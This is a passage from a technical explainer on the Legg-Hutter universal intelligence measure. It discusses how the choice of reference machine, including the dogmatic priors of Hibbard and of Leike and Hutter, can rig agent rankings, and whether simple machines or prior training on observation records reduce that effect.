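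### What more computing power would not fix

Even if a tester had a halting oracle and could compute Υ exactly, the score would still depend on the reference machine. The randomness of an infinite sequence doesn't, because changing the machine changes $K$ by only a bounded amount, which never makes a random sequence non-random. But a change of 10 bits in an environment's complexity can easily change a ranking of agents.

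In the 2009 conference version of his paper, Hibbard shows how extreme the effect can be. He picks an arbitrary environment and builds a machine on which the one-character program "1" produces it, while every other useful program has to start with eleven zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter had ranked a basic learner above Deep Blue. But if the chosen environment is chess, and Deep Blue earns 0.9 in it while the learner earns 0.01, Deep Blue's overall score is at least 0.45 and the learner's is at most 0.006.

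Hibbard proves that giving all environments equal weight can make the score meaningless, even though it would seem fairer. He considers finite-state environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

When the possible rewards are 0 and 1, for example, every environment that gives 1 after a certain action in a certain state has a counterpart that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns there. The two rewards therefore average 1/2, as they do for every other state and action, so every agent scores 1/2. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

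Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, because Υ doesn't weight environments equally. They are right, and Hibbard agrees that useful weights must let an agent predict the future from the past. But this requirement makes some bias unavoidable. Hibbard's finite score is computable, but it gives every agent the same value.

Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of universal Turing machine can give almost any agent a very high or very low score. For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is "left" and 1 forever otherwise. On a machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, an agent that starts with "left" scores at most 0.01, and any other agent scores at least 0.99. Swapping the rewards reverses these scores. The proof depends only on the agent's first action, so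 it applies even to the AIXI of another machine.

A second construction makes a chosen policy the best, even if that policy is to do nothing. In that case, the favoured environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, and gives reward 0 forever after any other action. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because it makes AIXI follow the chosen policy unless the policy's expected future reward is very low. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from the policy, and moves most of the weight to the copies.

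Limits on computation don't prevent a tester from rigging the score. An environment that checks only the agent's first action can respond within a few steps, so a tester could use such an environment to rig a bounded score and still compute it to any accuracy.

### Simple machines and prior training

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, and suggested using only simple ones. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it. The AIQ experiments give some support, since small changes to the machine often, but not always, left the ranking unchanged.

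The C-test makes its answers less dependent on the choice of reference machine by using questions that each have one explanation much simpler than the alternatives. If the shortest explanation is 10 bits shorter than the next one, switching to a machine that changes each length by less than 5 bits can't change the right answer. This protects the answers to individual questions, but not the weights of different environments in a sum.

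It is also hard to say which machines are simple. One could require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but the rigged machine for a dogmatic prior could meet that requirement. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs if departures from the favoured policy are to be worth less than 0.01. The length of the translator in the other direction depends on the length of that policy, which can be very short, as with "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for the machines that would come up most often if machines kept simulating one another at random, but no stable answer exists.

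Hibbard would use an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely with numbers. This openly biases the measure towards our world. He would also set a minimum program length, so that a few tiny environments can't dominate the score.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* suggests, in its author's comments, that training removes most of the problem. Before scoring the agent, the evaluator would update the weights on environments using a long record of observations from a world like ours. Environments that contradict the record drop out, and the author expects the machine's influence to fade as the record grows. The author would still start from a simple system, preferably the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining functions.

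Whether this works against a dogmatic prior depends on the record. Suppose the rigged machine gives the punishing environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. If the agent did nothing for all of the record's million cycles, the environment and the mixture predicted the record equally well, and the ratio is still 100 to 1. If the agent had acted differently even once and then received a reward, that would rule out the punishing environment. Even then, someone who knew the record could choose a new machine that favours an environment where the punishments start only after the record ends. Training therefore helps most if the tester fixes the machine first and the record includes many different actions.

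Updating on a record also makes the score harder to approximate. The tester has to divide by the record's probability, so, as with the relative score, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds.
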